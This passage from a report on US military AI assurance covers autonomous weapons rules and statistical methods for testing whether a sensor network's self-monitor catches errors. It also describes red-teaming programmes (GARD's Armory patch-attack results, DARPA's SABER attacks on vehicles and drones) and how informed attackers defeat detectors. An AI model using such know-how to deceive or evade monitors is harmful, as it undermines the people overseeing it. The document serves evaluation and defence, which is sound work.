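According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If an operator chose targets from the gateway's reports, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, but the operator could still be relying on a stated figure of 0.92 when the true figure is 0.77.

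The design of both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. The rule does not require manual control, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that it does not require a human in the loop. People must still decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive also requires training in the system's limitations and an interface that trained operators readily understand.

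Its testing rules bear more directly on systems in doubt. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. This resembles the choice between using a fallback and asking a person, although the trigger is a breach of those limits rather than a low confidence score.

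If the way the system operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. This requirement is hard to meet for a model that retrains itself every night in the field. Switching between models that engineers have already tested would probably be easier to justify. Senior officials must also approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need".

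These rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The memorandum also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An unarmed sensor network would therefore have to meet that standard.

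Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require ways for operators to intervene or stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would test the weapons against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version is less specific, and when Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

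Written requirements do not guarantee that anyone monitors a system in use. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance data. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are non-binding guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

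## Testing self-monitoring against an opponent

A monitor that flags every report catches all the gateway's errors, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. The claim that a system "knows when it is wrong" therefore means little until someone specifies which errors the monitor catches, in what conditions, with how many false alarms and against what kind of opponent. A sound test has six steps:

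1. State the claim so that a test could refute it.
2. Fix the number of false alarms that operators can handle.
3. Test the monitor under natural changes, such as unfamiliar weather and terrain.
4. Let attackers who know how the monitor works try to defeat it.
5. Test the whole system in the field, including its operators.
6. Test again after each adaptation.

The early steps require the fewest resources, so they can rule out a monitor that fails in ordinary rain before a red team spends time on it. A monitor that passes them still needs the later steps, because many of the detectors described earlier did well on simple attacks but failed once the attacker knew about them.

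### Stating the claim and fixing the budget

In the valley, a testable claim might be that the monitor flags at least 95% of the gateway's wrong "vehicle" reports within ten seconds in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The claim might assume that the opponent can put carts and loudspeakers beside the road but cannot open a sensor. If the monitor flags only 80% of the wrong reports under these conditions, or takes a minute to flag them, the claim is false. If the opponent opens a sensor, the claim no longer applies, and the commander can plan for that.

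The monitor also has to do better than a simple alternative. Suppose a rule that flags every report made in strong wind catches 85% of the errors, and the monitor catches 90% with the same number of false alarms. The monitor's extra computation then improves detection by only five percentage points.

The false-alarm budget depends on the operators' time. If they can check 20 false alarms a day and the gateway processes 10,000 inputs a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.2%. Engineers should choose the alarm threshold before the test and keep it fixed, because a threshold chosen afterwards will suit the test data better than later data. The budget also has to hold in bad conditions. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on calm days and 3% in wind would produce 300 false alarms on a windy day.

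### How many trials are enough

Suppose the monitor catches every error in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Errors in the test | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
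| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A monitor that flags every error in 30 trials could therefore still miss nearly one error in ten. Showing that it flags at least 95% of errors takes about 60 trials without a miss.

Each trial here is an error by the gateway, and a good classifier makes few errors. A gateway that is right 95% of the time needs about 6,000 reports to produce 300 errors, which takes four months at 50 vehicles a day. Engineers can collect errors faster by sending decoys or adding noise, but the result applies only to the kinds of error they provoked. They test the false-alarm rate on correct reports instead, and need about 1,500 with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

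The trials also have to be independent. If engineers collect 300 errors on ten nights, 30 per night, the errors from one night share the same wind, soil and temperature. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per night and r is the correlation between trials on the same night. With r = 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44, and the upper limit rises from 1% to between 6 and 7%. Thirty nights with ten trials each would be worth about 107.

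The calculation holds only if future cases come from the same source as the trials, so running more trials does not solve the problem of an opponent who can change tactics. A monitor that catches one cart design 300 times may miss the next design every time. Suppose the army builds ten different designs and the monitor catches them all. If the opponent picked a design at random from the same range of ideas, up to 26% of designs could still get through. A real opponent would look for a design that gets through and use it repeatedly.

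### Natural changes

For the third step, engineers should hold back whole conditions, such as all the recordings made in rain. If they instead hold back a random fifth of all recordings, parts of the same rainy night end up in both the training and test data, and the test measures how well the monitor handles a night it was trained on.

As with calibration, a good average can hide bad results in one condition, so engineers should report each condition separately. A monitor that caught 285 of 300 errors overall may have caught only 10 of the 20 that occurred on wet ground, and 20 errors are too few to estimate the detection rate there well.

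To sort results this way, someone has to record the conditions independently of the system under test. The Army's Multi-Purpose Sensing Area could help. *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* describes towers there that measure wind, precipitation and soil conditions. If the geophone monitor raises an alarm just as the towers record wet soil, engineers have evidence, independent of the geophones, of a natural cause.

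### Attackers who know the monitor

A test without adaptive attackers gives no reliable support for a defence's claims, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020). It adds that evaluators should try every attack that the defence's stated assumptions allow, not only weak standard ones. Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the defence's paper for possible weaknesses. They then designed an attack around those weaknesses, studied the result and tried again. Running a fixed set of attacks once cannot replace this process.

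The red team should try both to get wrong reports past the monitor and to make it flag correct ones as unreliable. A monitor that flags every decoy may still be useless if an opponent can disable it with a noisy generator.

The more skilled a red team is, the more convincing its failure to defeat a system. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) produced a way to check a team's skill. According to DARPA (2021), Google Research supplied "test dummies", defences built on common ideas that experts know to be broken, so that evaluators could practise finding the faults.

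An army could also use the dummies to measure how often its red team finds serious weaknesses. Suppose the team finds them in 60% of the dummies, and there is a 50% chance that a monitor has one. If the team then finds none in the monitor, that chance falls only to 29%. If the team had found them in 95% of the dummies, the chance would fall to 5%. Both results assume that the monitor's weaknesses are no harder to find than those of the dummies.

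### GARD and the Armory testbed

GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and better ways to test those defences. Its researchers came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. DARPA's *GARD* lists their releases, including Armory, a virtual testbed that runs a defence through repeatable scenarios, and APRICOT, a dataset for research on physical patches. Most of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates the programme.

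GARD's main lesson about testing was that designers often believed a defence would work across a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. Bruce Draper, who led the programme, likened its openness to that of cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports results from a driving simulator. A detector had to find objects in street-level or overhead images, using a camera alone or a camera with a depth sensor. The attack placed a patch in the scene and also falsified the depth readings if there were any. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. Each row of the table is based on 20 images.

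| View and sensors | Defence | Score without attack | Score under attack | False objects per image under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, camera | None | 0.79 | 0.38 | 43 |
| Street, camera and depth | None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 23 |
| Street, camera and depth | Compression | 0.89 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Overhead, camera | None | 0.65 | 0.05 | 56 |
| Overhead, camera and depth | None | 0.66 | 0.14 | 30 |
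| Overhead, camera and depth | Compression | 0.70 | 0.16 | 26 |

The defence compresses each image as a camera does when it saves a photograph, which may remove some of the fine detail that an attack relies on. It helped a little in the street scenes and hardly at all in the images taken from above, where a difference of 0.02 on 20 images could easily be due to chance. Adding a depth sensor helped more in most cases, although the attacker could alter its readings too.

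Armory gives no street-level result for the camera alone with the defence under this attack, because the attack could not be computed through that version of the compression step. Against a different, weaker patch attack, the camera scored 0.64 with the defence and 0.72 without it. An evaluator who had tested only the depth version would have missed this difference.

These figures describe the detector's errors. The published measures do not show whether the detector's confidence fell when it reported 56 false objects in an image. To test self-monitoring on the same scenes, engineers would also have to record which errors a monitor flagged and how often it flagged correct detections.

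The Pentagon's fiscal 2024 budget request included $10 million for GARD, which was due to end that year. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against patches and noise. That description only compares them with other defences, many of which fail, and includes no detection rate that a commander could use. A version of the software for general users, *Armory-library*, remains available.

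### Linking test ranges

A single test range has one kind of soil, one climate and a limited number of sensors. The Army Research Laboratory tried to overcome these limits with the Distributed Virtual Proving Ground, a facility that connects separate test sites. IoBT CRA's *ARL/IoBT Virtual Testing Ground announced by Army DEVCOM* (2021) traces the facility to the IoBT research alliance. According to the U.S. Army, the facility cuts the time needed to bring a university innovation to a field experiment with military systems from the usual weeks or months to days or hours. Researchers can run experiments at several sites at once, and the aim is to include thousands of devices.

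Westrich (2023), of the Army Research Laboratory, describes its experiments as live, virtual and constructive. In military usage, live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means simulated people with simulated equipment. In the valley, an army could combine all three. Twenty real geophones could detect passing trucks while an operator in another state handled the alarms and software simulated 500 more sensors. This would test whether the radio links and the operator can cope with the load, but it would not show how the 500 simulated sensors would behave in real mud.

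The Army worked with the Naval Research Laboratory and NATO to demonstrate the facility by connecting separate projects in AI, sensing and decision support. The demonstration showed that the projects could work together, but the Army's account includes no error rates.

IoBT CRA's *Demonstrations for RMB* lists videos of several functions relevant to self-monitoring. One lowers confidence in a neural network's output when the input is unusual, another keeps a position estimate correct when some sensors are compromised, and a third uses change detection to find anomalies quickly. The descriptions give no detection or false-alarm rates. By the formula above, a single successful demonstration is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95%.

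### SABER's attacks on vehicles and drones

DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to move red-teaming from the laboratory into the field. The undated programme page, *SABER*, states that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", which was the reason for starting the programme rather than a result of its tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) explained that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model.

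Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the threat. Mud, distance and changing light may make a printed patch that works indoors fail in the field. But an opponent may also combine a patch with jamming or a break-in to the computer network, and few laboratory studies test such combinations.

SABER is planned to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes its four stages:

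| Stage | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Plan the programme and its experiments |
| First exercise | 9 months | Attack autonomous ground vehicles |
| Second exercise | 9 months | Attack autonomous drones |
| Wrap-up | About 2 months | Review the lessons and write down the methods |

Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's briefing, gives the score for the red team's effectiveness:

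R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add up to 1. The target is to raise R by 20% over the baseline in the third experiment and by 40% in the fourth.

Suppose a ground vehicle averages 8 metres per second normally and 6 under attack, so P = 0.75. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4, R is 1.6. An attack that slows the vehicle to 4 metres per second raises R to 2.0, an increase of 25%. But R also reaches 2.0 if the vehicle still averages 6 metres per second and the attack takes half the time and money. A commander therefore cannot tell from a rise in R whether an attack slows the vehicle more or causes the same slowdown with less time and money.

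For drones, Bastian's briefing divides the mission failure rate by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P and therefore lower R. The formula works only if the success rate under attack replaces the failure rate.

Average speed is a poor measure of self-monitoring. The red team gets the same credit for lost speed whether the vehicle detects that its cameras are unreliable and slows down until it can check, or is completely fooled and takes a pointless detour. Engineers could distinguish these cases by recording the vehicle's estimate of its own uncertainty during each run. Bastian's briefing lists uncertainty estimation among the ground vehicle's AI components, so such records may exist, but the score does not use them.

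DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes stricter rules than those of most laboratory tests. The plan includes four levels of attacker knowledge, from full access to the system to almost none. The red team must consider several sensors at once and will vary how easily the defenders can notice an attack. Its results will include the effect on a person who supervises the system.

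Each event will last at least seven days. At a hypothetical ten runs a day, a week would give 70 runs, or about 17 for each level of knowledge. A vehicle that passed all 17 could still fail in up to 16% of such runs.

SABER also leaves out much of what a sensor network needs. DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, so the main tests may not include devices that check one another's reports. The programme assesses vulnerability and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

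DARPA awarded contracts worth $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BAE Systems had earlier built MindfuL, one of the monitors from DARPA's competency programme. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million DARPA contract on 4 May. Its contract covers physical attacks and includes field tests.

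If the 24 months began between February and May 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would end between March and June 2027, and the drone exercise about nine months later. DARPA's programme page lists no results. Participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may see only part of the findings. In March 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics described the risks as unknown. On this schedule, they are probably still unknown to the public in December 2026, though officials may know more.

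DARPA reports that in November 2025, soldiers used self-driving vehicles from RACER, its programme for off-road autonomy, as part of the opposing force in a live exercise at the National Training Center. The exercise tested whether the vehicles were useful to soldiers. Determining whether the vehicles detected their own errors would require a record of every error and of the vehicle's confidence at the time.

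### Testing again after each adaptation

A test result applies to the version of the model that engineers tested. If the gateway updates its model every night, the army can't run 300 trials on each version. Suppose it can stage 20 deceptions a night and rejects any update that misses one.

| True miss rate of the update | Chance that the test rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% |

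The nightly test would almost certainly catch an update that ruined the monitor. But it would let through more than a third of updates that left the monitor with a 5% miss rate, and it would reject nearly one in five good updates. Combining the results of 15 nights gives 300 trials, but if the model changed every night, those are trials of 15 different models. An army can avoid this problem by updating less often or by switching between a few models that it has tested thoroughly.

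The attackers also have to design new attacks for each updated model. An attack designed for the previous version may fail simply because the weights have changed, while a new attack of the same kind would work. Replaying old attacks therefore checks whether an update has reopened a known weakness, but provides little evidence about new ones. Even when the model stays the same, engineers should repeat the test if they change the alarm threshold, the set of sensors or the fallback rule, because each of these affects which errors reach the commander.

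### Official test guidance

The directive on autonomous weapons discussed in the previous section requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. It does not specify how testers should attack a neural network or how many trials they should run.

The Pentagon has a detailed six-phase procedure for testing ordinary cybersecurity, set out in a 2020 guidebook that Bastian's briefing cites. Testers first work out the requirements and the ways into a system, then look for weaknesses together with its engineers, and only later attack it as an enemy would. Like the order of steps above, this lets testers find simple faults before they run the expensive adversarial tests.

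According to the briefing, the Pentagon had no equivalent phases for AI security in March 2025. It also had no organisation with proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, and no range where such teams could combine physical and digital attacks. SABER is supposed to provide a model for these. The Pentagon's operational testing office and the National Security Agency are among its partners, which should make it easier to turn the results into official procedure.

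### Evidence from war

Only a record of a model's outputs can show that machine vision misread a decoy or camouflage in war, and armies have good reasons to keep such records secret. A photograph can prove that a decoy was there, and wreckage can prove that someone attacked it, but the attacker may have been a person looking at a screen.

Satellite pictures from 2023 show, for example, that Russia laid car tyres over the wings and bodies of parked bombers. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Moore's statement is informed testimony about how such models behave, but neither it nor the pictures establish that the tyres caused a weapon to miss a bomber.

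To assess self-monitoring, an army would also need to know how confident the system was when it made errors. Suppose an image classifier labels 40 tyre-covered aircraft and gets 30 wrong. If it reported low confidence for 27 of the 30, an operator could have caught most of the errors. If it reported high confidence for all 30, the operator would have had no warning. The attacks would have much the same outcome in both cases unless someone had acted on the low confidence.

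### The evidence by level

The table sorts the main studies by how close their testing came to combat. Benchmarks use stored data, including data recorded outdoors. Field trials use physical equipment, including robots in laboratories. A dash means that none of these studies took place at that level.

| Function | Benchmark | Simulation | Field trial | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Good results on familiar data and mixed results under shift (Guo and colleagues; Roschewitz and colleagues) | Lower calibration error on simulated data (*Expectation Consistency Loss*) | — | — |
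| Competence forecast | Rules for detecting errors in movement and price data (Shakarian and colleagues) | Forecasts for a car and a drone (Planer and Sierchio; Conlon and colleagues) | Estimated success rates of robot arms (Badithela and colleagues) | — |
| Deception detection | Informed attackers defeated most detectors (Carlini and Wagner; Tramèr and colleagues) | Good results for drone swarms and bait tasks (Park and Yoo; Wan and colleagues) | SABER under way, with no results on its programme page | Camouflage documented, but not its effect on a monitor |
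| Adaptation | Good results with a few labels and serious damage from poisoning (Kimura and colleagues; Cong and colleagues) | Little forgetting across five environments (Singh and colleagues) | Small gains for whole tasks on robots, a drone and a vehicle (Singh and colleagues) | — |
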